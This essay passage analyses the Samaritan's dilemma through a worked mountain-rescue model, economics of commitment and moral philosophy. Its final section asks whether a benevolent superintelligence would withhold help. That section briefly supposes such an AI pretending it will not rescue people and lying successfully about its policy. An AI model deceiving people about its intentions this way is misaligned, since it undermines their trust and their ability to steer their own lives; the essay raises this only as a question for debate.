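Even if one helper binds itself, others may step in. By the 1880s New York and Brooklyn, then separate cities, had ended public cash relief. City Limits recounts that reformers who had supported this, such as Josephine Shaw Lowell and Seth Low, hoped to create private charities that would lift families out of poverty without making them dependent. But a family deciding whether to save for the winter has little reason to care whether help would come from the city or a charity, so ending the city's relief does little to encourage saving if a charity will replace it.

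A helper that gives up the means to rescue also abandons people who did nothing to cause their trouble. This is why refusing every rescue did worse than discretion in the worked model once careful climbers had a 2 percent chance of an accident.

### Refusing one call for the sake of later ones

A team that keeps its helicopter might refuse one call so that later climbers take its notice seriously. Robert Barro and David Gordon worked out the equivalent for inflation in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983). In their example, people expect low inflation as long as the government has kept its word. If it surprises them, they expect high inflation for a while, which leaves the country worse off. A government that cares enough about the future can therefore keep its word without a law forcing it to. But it can't sustain the ideal policy, because the lower the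 inflation it has promised, the more it would gain from a surprise. It ends up between the ideal policy and discretion, closer to discretion the less it cares about the future.

In the worked model, leaving a stranded climber on the mountain causes a loss 790 greater than fetching him. If this makes later climbers careful, the loss per climb falls from 21 to 13, which makes up for the refusal after 99 climbs. With 300 climbers a year, that takes less than one season. But this assumes that later climbers all hear about the refusal and expect to be refused too. If they think bad weather grounded the helicopter, the man's death won't make them more careful.

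Refusals also can't make climbers more careful if everyone knows when the team will disband. Suppose it will disband after ten seasons. In the tenth, a refusal can't influence any later climbers, so the team will fly. Climbers know this, so a refusal in the ninth season can't make them careful in the tenth, and the team will fly in the ninth as well. By the same reasoning, it will fly in every earlier season too.

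Schmidtchen (2002), in *To Help or Not to Help*, called Buchanan's problem basically one of time inconsistency and examined three ways out of it. The helper could punish an idle recipient when the game repeats, change the order of play, or hand the decision to an agent. He concluded that only the agent works. The other two might fail because helping is the Samaritan's dominant strategy in Buchanan's active table, so she helps even if she moves first, and she also helps in the last round of any game with a known end.

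Many relationships have no known end, however. Suppose the ranks in Buchanan's active table are amounts, and both players value next season at 90 percent of this one. The helper gives as long as the recipient works. If he is idle for a season, she refuses for the next two and then resumes giving. If she ever gives in early, he concludes that she always will, and he never works again.

Under this plan, he gains 1 from a season of idleness and then loses about 1.7, so he works. If he is idle anyway, sticking to her refusal is worth about 36 to her over all future seasons, while giving in is worth 31. Her threat is therefore credible, and Schmidtchen's conclusion cannot hold for every repeated version of the game.

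He still has a point, because repetition makes the good outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both players expect her always to help and him never to work, neither gains by changing alone. The prospect of forgiveness also weakens the punishment. Once he has been idle, two seasons of refusal give each of them 2 a season, but starting afresh at once would give them 4 and 3. If they can talk to each other, they will be tempted to start afresh, and he can foresee this.

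Koboldt (1995), in *Rational Samaritans, Strategic Moves, and Rule-Governed Behavior*, studied single and repeated versions of Buchanan's game, and what follows if both players are rational, both know it, and both know that the other knows it. The argument that works backward from the last season depends on this assumption. A recipient who suspects that the helper may be stubborn has to take her refusals seriously, even when he knows the last season is near.

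Koboldt also modelled strategies as finite automata, simple machines with a limited number of states that determine what they do next. The plan above needs only four states: helping, refusing for the first season, refusing for the second, and having given in. Buchanan's remedy has to overcome a human helper's tendency to reconsider whether refusing is worth it, which such a machine lacks.

Schmidtchen's conclusion about changing the order of play also depends on the helper having only two options. Sescon argues that if she can choose how much to give, she can gain by moving first. In his farming example, she would send just enough food to cover the family's shortfall, and they would have no reason to work less. She must then not add to the gift if they work less anyway.

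### Handing over the decision

Schelling noticed that people sometimes make a threat credible by giving the decision to someone with a different character. Extortionists employ thugs, and a government may conspicuously give authority to a commander whose temperament everyone knows. Buchanan's Samaritan needs a milder agent, who prefers to help people who work and turn away people who don't. According to Sescon, Buchanan's essay already contained a version of this delegation, in which the agent follows norms the helper chose in advance.

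The best-known example comes from central banking. Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 that a government tempted to create surprise inflation should appoint a central banker who cares more about stable prices than the public does. People would expect lower inflation because they know the banker's priorities. But such a banker would do too little about unemployment when the economy suffers a shock, so Rogoff concluded that the banker should still give unemployment some weight.

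The climber example can illustrate this if flights vary in cost. Suppose half of all accidents happen in calm weather, when a flight costs 100, and half in storms, when it costs 300. A team that gives the climber's losses full weight flies in both, so he packs light and the total is 21, as before. Now suppose the decision belongs to a manager who counts the climber's losses at only a fifth of their value. A rescue is worth 198 to her, so she sends the helicopter in calm weather but not in storms. The climber's expected loss from an accident rises from 10 to 505, and he takes care. If careful climbers still have a 2 percent chance of an accident, the total is 19.1, which is better than with a team that always flies (21) or never does (28).

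Giving the decision to a manager may only move the problem to whoever can appoint and dismiss her. If a climber is stranded in a storm, the family can telephone the manager's employers, who would like to send the helicopter. Bennett McCallum raised this objection in 1995 to a related proposal, in which a central banker's contract penalises inflation. The government has to enforce the contract, and it is as tempted as before to allow inflation. A rescue service has one advantage, because its manager needs protection from interference only until the emergency is over. However, she knows when she decides that she may lose her job the next morning.

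Delegating to a tougher agent does not always help either. Jakob Svensson suggested in 2000 that foreign aid donors should delegate to an agency less concerned with poverty than they are, so that recipient governments would not neglect the poor to attract money. In *Samaritan agents?* (2003), Hagen found that whether this helps depends on the donor. Donors who don't care much about redistribution would gain from committing a larger share of aid to places where it is less productive. An agent less concerned with inequality would tend to send the money where it achieves the most, the opposite of what these donors need.

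The agent's decisions can also affect people outside the bargain. *The Samaritan bureaucracy in international transfers* extends Buchanan's model to aid that passes through a bureaucracy and affects many people besides its intended recipient. The aid can, for example, strengthen a corrupt regime or worsen a social conflict. Delegation does nothing about these harms unless the agent has a reason to care about them.

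### Contracts, laws and charters

The team could sign a contract to pay a third party 1,000 if it ever flies. Rescuing a stranded climber is worth 790 to the team, so the penalty would deter a rescue if enforced. But the third party receives nothing if the team doesn't fly, so when a call comes, it would rather accept 500 and waive the rest, and the team would gladly pay that. A climber who expects this renegotiation will still leave the stove in the car.

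A law is harder to renegotiate quickly. Officials can still break it and ask for forgiveness later, as the Bank of England did under the Act of 1844, and lawmakers feel the same compassion as everyone else. According to ProMarket, Buchanan suggested constitutional rules for a whole society, as well as small groups whose members would influence one another.

The Chicago Relief and Aid Society, a charity founded in 1850 and run by local businessmen, came close to this. Skarbek (2016), in *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma*, traces its rules to ethical values its members shared, and argues that the rules were well suited to reducing the Samaritan's dilemma. The Society helped people who needed temporary assistance because of sickness or other misfortune. It presumed applicants deserved help until a careful examination proved otherwise, but it cut off anyone who seemed to intend to live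 on charity. It found jobs for able-bodied men instead of giving them relief, sent destitute newcomers back to the cities they had come from, and did not directly help people with claims on other charities.

The great fire of October 1871 left about 100,000 Chicagoans homeless, and the mayor handed all relief donations to the Chicago Relief and Aid Society. Before the fire, the Society had helped roughly 1,400 to 1,600 families a year. By May 1873 it had helped more than 39,000, and by that winter the number receiving relief had fallen by 86.5 percent. Skarbek credits the decline to the Society's rules and to its directors, who knew the relevant trades and whose own fortunes depended on the city's recovery.

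This is a single case with nothing to compare it to. Rebuilding the city created plenty of work, so the number of families on relief would probably have fallen under looser rules too, and Skarbek's figures don't separate the effect of the rules from that of the recovery. The rules could affect only how long people relied on relief, because the hope of aid hadn't caused the losses.

The Society also gave in to pressure. It still had a large surplus when the financial panic of 1873 put people out of work, and when unemployed workers demanded that it distribute the money, it extended its help to another 9,710 families. This may have been right, but it suggests that a charter works less well when a charity has unspent money and people are demanding it.

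Conditional help also requires somebody to judge who deserves it. *Rationality & Welfare*, a study of American debates about poverty between 1875 and 1935, reports that the Society's superintendent, Charles Trusdall, thought many healthy men were out of work because they were lazy. If he was wrong about some of them, the Society was punishing them for being unemployed when there were no jobs. Chicago's city council investigated a complaint about the Society in 1875 and found no prejudice on grounds of nationality or religion, but it is harder to determine who was lazy.

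### Sending a bill

All these devices require the helper to be ready to leave somebody in trouble. It would be easier to change what the climber pays for his own carelessness.

Suppose the team always comes and then charges the climber 200, the cost of the flight. An accident now costs him 210 instead of 10. If he packs light, he expects to lose 21 per climb. If he takes care, he spends 8 and expects to lose another 1.05, for a total of 9.05, so he takes care. This is the best outcome in the model, and the team never has to refuse anyone.

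| Policy | Total cost if careful climbers have a 0.5 percent chance of an accident | Total cost if they have a 2 percent chance | Must the team be ready to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fly, no charge | 21 | 21 | No |
| Never fly | 13 | 28 | Yes, every call |
| Harder manager | 10.8 | 19.1 | Yes, in storms |
| Help only the careful | 9.05 | 12.2 | Yes, if a careless climber calls |
| Always fly, charge 200 | 9.05 | 12.2 | No |

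The figures for the policies that involve refusing assume that climbers believe them.

A charge of 75 would be enough to make this climber careful. The reason to charge the full 200 is that climbers differ. A climber with a bad back, for whom care costs 25, would rather pack light and risk the bill. He is right to, because care would save him and the team only 19.95 in total. A ban on packing light would force him to carry the stove anyway.

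The team has less reason to waive a bill than to go back on a refusal to rescue. Collecting the bill moves 200 from the climber to the team, so there is no net loss if the team values his money as much as its own. Refusing to rescue him loses 790. The team may still waive the bill for climbers who seem sorry enough. If it collects only one bill in three, the climber expects to pay about 67 and leaves the stove behind again.

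Charges fail to encourage care when people cannot pay or misjudge the danger. A climber with only 50 can lose no more than 60 from an accident, so he skips care, which would save him an expected 5.70 but cost 8. A climber who can pay also skips it if he believes that packing light raises his risk to just 3 percent, because he then expects care to save him only 5.25. Charging someone hit by a rock that nobody could have foreseen changes no one's behaviour and adds to the victim's misfortune. If a climber dies, the charge can be collected only from what he leaves behind. The fear of dying is a stronger reason for care than any bill, but the bill is meant to make the climber think about the crew as well.

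A climber who fears the bill may also delay calling until his injuries are worse and the flight is more dangerous. For this reason, the Mountain Rescue Association, which represents American rescue teams, opposes charging for rescues. The worked model leaves out the effects of delay. If delay raises the climber's loss and the cost of the flight by enough, a full charge could do more harm than good.

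### Insurance, conditions and help in kind

Requiring climbers to buy insurance at the trailhead avoids the problem of people who can't pay for their rescue afterwards. But if everyone pays the same premium, climbers have no more reason to be careful than when a permit fee paid for rescue flights. To give them a reason, the insurer has to check their packs and charge according to what they carry, perhaps 1 for a climber with two stoves and 20 for a climber with one.

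Coate (1995) argues for giving insurance instead of money to people who are too poor to buy it or would rather rely on charity. To use invented numbers, suppose a poor man has a one in ten chance of losing 100, and a policy that covers the loss costs 10. He expects his neighbours to give him 80 if he suffers the loss, so going without insurance costs him only 2 on average. If the government gives him 10 in cash, he spends it on something else, and his neighbours still face an average cost of 8. If the government buys him the policy, his neighbours pay nothing and he gets back the full 100 if he suffers the loss.

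The same reasoning applies to other help in kind. Neil Bruce and Michael Waldman argued in *Transfers in Kind* (1991) that a government which expects to help people again later may do better to give them something like training than money, which they could spend quickly before coming back for more. After the Chicago fire, the Society gave most families building materials to put up their own houses. It also supplied more than 5,000 sewing machines, many of them to women who had earned their living as seamstresses. In Sescon's terms, this kind of aid complements effort.

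Giving the climber a free stove would achieve nothing, because he objects to the weight. A stove kept in a hut high on the mountain might work, since he wouldn't have to carry it.

The helper can also reward care. Miquel-Florensa (2013), in *Dynamic contractual incentives in the face of a Samaritans's dilemma*, considers a funder who can see whether a project is finished but not how much the people running it have invested. The funder cannot commit to stop paying before the project is finished, so threatening to stop is useless. The paper works out which payments would give the people running the project the best incentives.

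In theory, rescuing only climbers who took care works as well as a charge, but the rule is hard to keep. A careless climber who calls anyway needs help as much as any other, and the team would lose 790 by refusing. Conditions are easier to enforce when less is at stake. New Hampshire, for example, rescues everybody but can bill hikers whose negligence got them into trouble. It also sells an inexpensive card that protects holders from the bill unless they were reckless. A team with one helicopter and two calls could reasonably go to the careful climber first, since it has to leave one of them waiting.

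Finally, the authorities can forbid the risk, as Kydland and Prescott proposed for building on the flood plain. Refusing is easy at this stage because nobody is in danger yet. A ranger who checks packs at the trailhead saves up to 11.95 per climb, less the cost of the check. She can see whether a climber has a second stove but not whether he will turn back in time.

### Simply keeping to the plan

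Some philosophers think a rational helper doesn't need to bind itself in these ways. If the best plan in January was never to fly, a rational team will stay home in July, even if it hasn't sold the helicopter or hired a hard manager.

Edward McClennen developed this view in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), which compares three kinds of planners. A myopic chooser adopts the plan that looks best and drops it when something else looks better. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and either picks only plans he will later want to carry out or gives something up to bind himself. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and follows it because he has adopted it. On the mountain, the myopic team posts a notice and flies anyway, the sophisticated team sells the helicopter, and the resolute team keeps the helicopter and stays at home. McClennen argued that resolute choosers do better by their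 own standards, since they get the benefits of commitment without giving anything up to bind themselves.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka had already described a hard case for this view in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money. A reliable brain scanner will detect at midnight whether you intend to drink, and any money you win will be in your account before the time comes to drink. You may not arrange a penalty for failing to drink or use any other trick.

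You know tonight that you will have nothing to gain by drinking the toxin tomorrow afternoon, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink it. Kavka concluded that we cannot form an intention just because having it would benefit us, because we need reasons for the action itself. If he is right, the team cannot simply decide in January to leave a man to die in July, however much good the intention would do.

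David Gauthier disagreed. He had argued in the 1980s that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when doing so leaves you worse off. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994) he proposed a narrower test, that it is rational to carry out a plan if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. On this test it is rational to drink the toxin, because a day's illness with a million dollars is better than neither. But it is not rational to carry out a threat that has failed, because you would have been better off never making it.

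Gauthier's test gives the rescue team a mixed answer. If a lone climber calls, the threat has failed. The team loses 1,000 by leaving him there, while a team with no plan would have lost 210, so it should fly. With 300 climbers a season, the test could be extended to the whole policy. A team with no plan expects to lose 6,300. If climbers believe the team will refuse, it loses 2,400 on care and 1,000 for each call it ignores, so it still does better than a team with no plan after three refusals but worse after a fourth.

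In the 1990s the philosopher Michael Bratman offered another test, which is roughly that a planner should ask whether he would later regret having given up the plan. Someone who means to have one glass of wine and has five will probably regret it, so he has a reason to stop at one. But nobody who has received the million will regret not having drunk the toxin. By this test, a team might stay at home when a refusal would make next year's climbers careful, but in that case refusing already had some value when the call came. The hard case is the last climber, whose death would influence nobody. There the team is like the person holding the toxin, except that somebody else would suffer if it kept to its plan.

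Even if resolute choice is rational, the climber has to know that the team is resolute, and until somebody calls, a resolute team looks the same as a bluffing one. Kavka's billionaire has a brain scanner, and Gauthier assumed that people can often tell what others are disposed to do, but the climber has only the notice and what he knows about people who volunteer for mountain rescue. Researchers have proposed similar principles for artificial agents, whose reasoning others might be able to inspect.

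## Whether a benevolent helper should ever withhold rescue

Even a team that could keep a promise never to fly might be wrong to keep it. Suppose a climber who ignored the notice radios for help, the helicopter works and the weather is good enough to fly. He will die if the team stays, but refusing him would lead later climbers to expect a refusal and pack the second stove.

### Two kinds of benevolence

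Benevolence can mean doing the most good in each case, or following the policy that does the most good overall, even when breaking it would do more good in a particular case. The two differ when people act on what they expect the helper to do.

A rescue team that decides case by case may plan in January never to fly and still want to fly in July, because the climber calling for help has already packed. The team can consider how refusing him would affect next year's climbers, but a refusal can no longer change how he prepared.

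A rescue team that judges by policy compares policies in both January and July by how much good each does for everyone who acts on it. It gets the same answer both times, so it has no reason to abandon its plan. The commitment problem therefore arises for benevolent teams that decide case by case, though a team that judges by policy, like McClennen's resolute one, still has to convince the climbers that it will keep to its plan.

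The difficulty for policy benevolence is that if no later climber will ever hear about the refusal, keeping to the policy lets someone die and gains nothing. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called such loyalty to a rule "rule worship", because the only reason for having the rule was its good results. A defender can answer that climbers packed stoves because they correctly predicted that the team would stay at home, and that they would have been careless if the team had been ready to fly. That is a reason to want to be a team that stays at home, but the philosopher Derek Parfit doubted that it is also a reason to leave this man on the mountain.

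### Parfit on making oneself act wrongly

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit thought it can be right to make oneself disposed to act wrongly. He was discussing consequentialism, the family of moral theories whose one ultimate aim is that outcomes be as good as possible. He called people who always try to do whatever would make the outcome best "pure do-gooders". He argued that if everyone were like this, the outcome might be worse, even if nobody ever chose the wrong act, because most happiness comes from loving particular people and from other strong desires, which pure do-gooders would have to suppress.

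A rescue team that always does what is best for the climber on the radio is a pure do-gooder in Parfit's sense. Its disposition does harm in another way, because climbers come to expect rescue. Parfit didn't think such effects refute consequentialism, because a consequentialist who knows about them will conclude that people should have other motives.

Parfit's example is Clare, who gives her child a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. As a consequentialist, she believes she acted wrongly. But she acted out of love for her child, and it would be wrong for her to lose that love, since the world would be worse without it. Parfit called this "blameless wrongdoing".

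Parfit gave counterexamples to the claim that if it was right to acquire a motive, it is right to act on it. In one, two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One has a bomb and has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats, so he can force the other to work as his slave. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who ignores threats, and the owner of the bomb can see that he has. Later the owner forgets this and demands a coconut, threatening to set off the bomb. The slave refuses, the owner sets it off, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational for the slave to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it that day, because refusing was disastrous for him and better for nobody.

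The climber who never read the notice resembles the man who forgot. Suppose the team could have taken a drug in January that would make it ignore every call, and that this would have made climbers careful enough to justify taking it. On Parfit's reasoning, it could be right to take the drug and still wrong to leave the man in July.

The team would also find it hard to claim Clare's excuse. In a harder version of her case, she saves her child's life and several strangers die. She can say that she had no reason to expect her love to lead to such deaths, and that she couldn't have stopped loving him in time. The team, however, should expect one or two accidents a season if there are 300 careful climbers and each has a 0.5 percent chance of an accident. And unless it really has taken a drug, it can change its mind in the time it takes to walk to the helicopter. If it can do so while the climber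 is alive, a consequentialist of Parfit's kind would want it to, unless this refusal will protect enough other people.

David Gauthier was not convinced by these cases, and Parfit tried again in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). But Gauthier's narrower 1994 test also implies that the team should fly to a lone climber, so he and Parfit agree on that case.

### The case for withholding

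The strongest case for withholding rescue requires that refusal prevent more harm than it allows, that the people left behind had fair warning, and that no gentler means are available. It doesn't depend on loyalty to a plan.

Sometimes refusal does prevent more harm. On the flood plain, a government that never built a levee would have halved the total cost. But people there stand to lose mostly property. A blanket refusal on the mountain lets people die, including some climbers who packed everything and were hit by a rock.

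If the costs of flights and accidents were all deaths, the numbers that favoured refusal in the worked model would mean a crew member dying on about one flight in eight. A team with that record would have stopped flying to protect its own members. If the costs are mostly fuel and lost sleep, the case for refusal depends on adding up many small burdens until they outweigh a life. Some people think no number of tired pilots could outweigh a life. Others point out that a government makes the same trade whenever it decides how much to spend on road safety.

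Some of what people do differently because they are protected can also benefit them. *The Risk Protection Value of "Moral Hazard"* (2025), a study of American health insurance, found that the extra medical care people use because they are insured can account for more than half of the insurance's value as protection against risk. Economists usually count that extra care as a cost. The worked model already counts the effort the climber saves by packing light as a benefit, but a rescue team that counted only accidents would overestimate the harm its rescues do.

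Fair warning matters because it gives people a chance to avoid the danger. The climber could have packed the stove, but his twelve-year-old daughter on the same rope had no say in what he packed. Refusing to help an idle parent likewise affects children who have no control over the parent's choices. Adults can also miss a warning, like a family that wrongly thinks its ordinary house insurance covers floods, or be in no state to act on it, like a person with an addiction.

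The warning also has to be believable. The climber in the story had good reason to think the notice was a bluff. If the team then refuses to rescue him, he dies because he believed the better evidence. Any helper that starts to refuse after years of helping will harm somebody in this way, since the first people it turns away will have the least reason to expect it. Lenders to Lehman Brothers were in a similar position, though they lost only money.

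Fair warning might not be enough to justify withholding rescue. If a council fences off a quarry and puts up signs, a man who climbs the fence and falls can't complain that the council failed to protect him. But it doesn't follow that council workers who have a rope may leave him there.

The weakest part of the case for withholding rescue is the claim that nothing gentler would work. According to FEE, withholding aid is the only way to stop the needy working less. On the mountain, billing climbers for rescue made them just as careful as refusing it would have, and left nobody to die. Where bills fail, compulsory insurance or a check at the trailhead can help. Anyone who wants to refuse rescue has to show that these measures fail even in combination, and that their failure does more harm than the deaths.

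A defender of refusal can reply that gentler means, such as trailhead checks and compulsory insurance premiums, burden every careful climber in order to spare the few who would ignore a warning. This is a fair point, but most people would rather show a ranger their gear than live under a rule that leaves somebody to die.

### Making an example of somebody

Suppose all of those conditions hold, the team stays in the hut, and next year's climbers pack their stoves. The team has then used one man's death to teach other people. Many philosophers, following Immanuel Kant, hold that nobody may treat a person merely as a means to somebody else's good.

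The team can answer that it never wanted the climber to die. It would have been delighted if he had got down by himself, and later climbers could still have learned the lesson, because they only needed to see that the helicopter stayed on the ground. This distinguishes the team from somebody who kills to frighten others. But the team could have saved him, and it let him die so that other people would learn. If nobody was going to learn anything, the team wasn't using him, but then its only reason not to rescue him was its policy.

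This objection has little force against helping Buchanan's idle recipient less. If he goes short for a month, he can find work the month after, and the Samaritan can then help him again. He learns from his own hardship and may end up better off. A climber who is left to die cannot benefit in this way, so anyone who recommends strategic courage on the mountain has to justify it by the benefit to strangers.

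Courts do something similar when they imprison a thief partly to deter other thieves. Those who accept this do so because he is guilty and the sentence fits the crime. The climber may not be guilty of anything. The economist Mark Pauly wrote in 1968 that moral hazard has little to do with morality, and *What's so moral about the moral hazard?* (2009) agrees that there is nothing inherently moral about taking more risks once insured. *Moral Dimensions of Moral Hazards* (Braynen, 2013) argues that moral hazards are not morally neutral. Braynen's view looks stronger in the climber's case, because his lighter pack puts a helicopter crew in danger. But a court that found him guilty of endangering the crew would fine him rather than sentence him to death.

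### Leaving people to their choices

Some people would refuse to rescue the climber for the simpler reason that he chose the risk. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson attacked a theory of this kind, which she called "luck egalitarianism". On this view, society should compensate people for bad luck they could not have avoided, but not for the foreseeable results of their own choices.

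Anderson's main example is an uninsured driver who makes an illegal turn and causes a crash. The ambulance crew learns that he was at fault and uninsured, and leaves him to die by the road. On the strictest version of the theory, Eric Rakowski's, the crew has done him no injustice. Anderson accepted that there are practical reasons to treat everyone first and settle questions of fault later. But she pointed out that if a court finds the driver at fault while he is still on a respirator, then on Rakowski's view he has no claim of justice to stay on it.

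Anderson listed others whom the theory would abandon. Rakowski thought people who build on a flood plain choose the risk of a flood, since they could live elsewhere. Anderson asked whether all Americans must crowd into Utah to qualify for disaster relief. Firefighters, miners and mountain rescuers also choose dangerous work. A rescue team that refused everyone who had chosen to be on the mountain would have to refuse its own stranded rangers. Going uninsured is not always careless either. A parent who has had a run of bad luck may stop paying premiums to buy food, and Anderson thought this could be morally obligatory.

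Some defenders of responsibility reply that Anderson has misdescribed them. Christiano (1999) argued that luck egalitarians need not accept her account of their view. Another reply is that a person with no claim of justice may still have a humanitarian claim. A course page on Anderson's article, Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160*, suggests that a theorist can concede that equality isn't everything and care for people on humanitarian grounds. On this reply, the crew saves the driver out of kindness. But the Samaritan's dilemma arises when everyone can count on such kindness. *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism* acknowledges that a society which treated negligent victims as they turned up would invite others to go without insurance.

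Richard Arneson, a luck egalitarian himself, has a more generous reply. Arneson (1999) describes the ideal as a society where people's prospects differ only because of voluntary choice or faulty conduct. But Anderson reports that he had also argued that foresight, perseverance and strength of will depend partly on genes and upbringing. It can be unfair to hold people fully responsible for lacking them, so society may protect the imprudent from themselves, for instance with compulsory pensions. Anderson objected that this tells citizens they are too stupid to run their own lives.

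The Samaritan's dilemma gives a reason to make people insure that does not assume they are foolish. Friedrich Hayek, a critic of the welfare state, argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that once the public accepts a duty to relieve extreme need, it may require people to provide against that need themselves. The government can tell a driver that he should pay his share in advance because nobody is going to leave him by the road.

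Anderson's argument was about what people deserve, whereas the case for withholding rescue is about how it would change other people's behavior. Someone could agree that the driver deserves care and still think that refusing him would save more drivers. To answer this argument, Anderson has to rely on her own theory, which guarantees every law-abiding citizen access at all times to the conditions of a free life, a guarantee that would mean little if it lapsed whenever someone's death would deter others.

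She kept the cost down by limiting what the guarantee covers. In her example, a negligent driver may suffer far more from her son's death in the crash than from an injured leg, but society owes her surgery for the leg and no compensation for the grief. On the flood plain, this would mean sending boats for everybody but not necessarily rebuilding the houses. A government could keep a promise not to pay for houses much more easily than a promise not to send boats.

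William Galston of the Brookings Institution drew a similar line at a conference transcribed in NASI's *Revisiting the Ethical Basis of Social Insurance* (2007). He saw no mistake in an insurance system that treats losses people help cause differently from other losses. But he also said that citizens must decide which outcomes are intolerable even when the victim helped cause them. Someone who accepts both points can charge the climber for his flight but must still send the helicopter.

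### Whether help does the harm

All of this assumes that help makes people careless enough to matter. The political scientist Deborah Stone thinks this worry has done more damage than the help. In *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (2008), which takes Buchanan's title but reverses his complaint, she argues that American politicians and economists spent three decades persuading people that "help is harmful", and that the real moral hazard is walking away from people in need.

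Stone first objects to how the doctrine's supporters describe the people who need help. In a passage Swanson quotes in *American Samaritans*, she writes that to believe help is harmful, one has to think of it as "something people can do without". Once supporters describe a hungry man's dinner as a reward, they can easily show that rewards make people lazy. She agrees that it is often best to show people how to help themselves, but argues that individuals cannot meet the needs people care about most in politics, such as health insurance and safe housing, however hard they try.

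Stone also counts harm to the helpers. Agencies tell home-care aides not to become attached to their clients, so the aides do small kindnesses in secret and feel ashamed of them. Stone thinks that people who constantly hear that helping is wrong have to harden themselves, and that many withdraw from public life because they don't want to belong to "a club of meanies". Buchanan thought people had become too soft to refuse, whereas Stone thinks they are kind and have been taught to refuse.

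The stories about the aides illustrate this harm but don't measure it. Showing that fear of dependence has done more harm than dependence itself would require figures for both. Ann Crittenden, who reviewed the book sympathetically for The American Prospect, called it overly anecdotal and complained that Stone wrote as if nobody had ever cheated on welfare. Crittenden wrote that moral hazard is real in social programmes, as it is in bank bailouts. The studies of flood insurance and farming support her, while most of the studies of naloxone, where lives are at stake, support Stone.

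Stone's arguments also fit some recipients better than others. At the 2007 conference she discussed a 1989 advertisement in which insurers showed a man at work and asked why people who take no risks should pay for somebody else's. She answered that the man is building a day-care centre or an office block, not doing extreme sports, and that other people benefit from the risks he takes. The climber is doing extreme sports, so this argument gives nobody a reason to pay for his helicopter. That leaves her other argument, that a man freezing to death isn't asking for a reward.

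Buchanan's defenders would say that Stone overlooks the Samaritan. In ProMarket's sympathetic account, Buchanan's ethic of responsibility is an ethic of equality. When one person works and gives while the other takes and does nothing, the two are not equals, and the helper restores the balance by expecting some effort. On this view, it is condescending to expect nothing from someone capable of effort.

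Anderson accepted part of this. She criticised the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs's proposal for an unconditional basic income because it would pay able-bodied surfers as much as struggling parents, and she pointed out that a work requirement would allow a much higher income. So she and Buchanan could agree that a helper may ask an able-bodied adult to work for a living. They disagree about the driver on the respirator. Buchanan's ethic gives little guidance there, because the driver can't make an effort and won't get a second chance to.

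## Whether a benevolent superintelligence would face the problem

Every helper so far has given up something to help. A benevolent superintelligence might give up almost nothing, so it isn't obvious that it would have anything to regret when people relied on it.

Nobody seems to have published an analysis of this question in Buchanan's terms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, raised a similar worry in *Free to Optimize* (2009), that people might stop using their own strength if they believed help was certain. But he was writing about what makes a life good, and he did not discuss Buchanan, Kydland or Prescott. The argument below is an inference that combines his worry with theirs.

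1. A benevolent superintelligence cares about each person's welfare.
2. It can rescue people from almost any harm.
3. People foresee that it will rescue them.
4. They therefore take less care.
5. Their carelessness is a real loss, by the superintelligence's own standards.
6. It would therefore want to bind itself not to rescue them, at least sometimes.

### Whether people would count on it

A superintelligence could care about people in more than one way. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposed an AI that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. Yudkowsky said several times that he expected to revise the idea. Such an AI might rescue people more or less often than they asked, depending on what they would want on reflection.

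In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) instead propose an AI that tries to preserve and increase people's power, which they measure by how many different goals each person could attain and how reliably. Someone who is certain to get whichever of two things he chooses has one bit of power, and someone who can choose among four has two bits. The AI gives extra weight to people with little power, and a parameter, ξ, sets how much. If one person loses his only bit, no gain to others who started with one bit each can make up for it unless there are at least 2^ξ of them, which is 1,024 people when ξ is 10. Such an AI would be very reluctant to leave one climber to die so that a thousand others could live slightly better, although it might do so to save several lives.

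Step 2 is nearly true by definition, but it makes step 5 less likely to hold, because whatever lets a superintelligence rescue almost anyone probably also lets it carry out each rescue with few resources.

People would probably foresee the rescues, and might expect more than they got. Yudkowsky wrote in *Free to Optimize* that people pray even when there are no gods, so they would certainly pray to anything that resembled one. He also asked whether a helper could pretend that it wouldn't help and then help anyway, but thought this had worked badly for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who ran the US Federal Reserve before and during the 2008 financial crisis. A superintelligence might lie more successfully. But people may want to steer their own lives and not merely believe that they do, and Yudkowsky thought a friendly AI should respect that.

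Heitzig and Potham's basic model leaves out step 3. People in the model respond to what the AI has already done and do not foresee its policy. Their expectations are much like the mechanical ones under which Kydland and Prescott accepted that control theory would work. An AI that planned with this model would miss how its willingness to rescue affects people who can predict it.

The evidence on floods, farming and naloxone gives step 4 mixed support. Knowing the helper's record seems to matter, and a superintelligence would soon have a record everybody knew. A superintelligence might also remove some of the other reasons to be careful, such as the withdrawal that naloxone causes or a cold night on the mountain before the helicopter comes. Yudkowsky's example was parents who give a child a hundred-million-dollar trust fund. He noted that some of these children never become strong, though others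 turn out well.

### When rescue costs nothing

In the worked model, the climber takes care only if k < (p − q)r, although care lowers the total cost to him and the rescuer whenever k < (p − q)(r + c). If c, the cost of a flight, is zero, the two conditions are the same, so the climber takes care exactly when he should and the waste disappears. The table gives the total cost per climb with the original numbers.

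| | Flight costs 200 | Flight costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **He is careless, the team flies** | 21 | 1 |
| **Believed blanket refusal** | 13 | 13 |
| **He is careful, the team still flies** | 9.05 | 8.05 |

Climbers who expect free rescue are as careless as before, but they are now right not to take care, because it would cost more than it saved anyone. Step 4 is true in this case, but step 5 is false. A superintelligence that convinced climbers it would never rescue them would raise the cost from 1 to 13.

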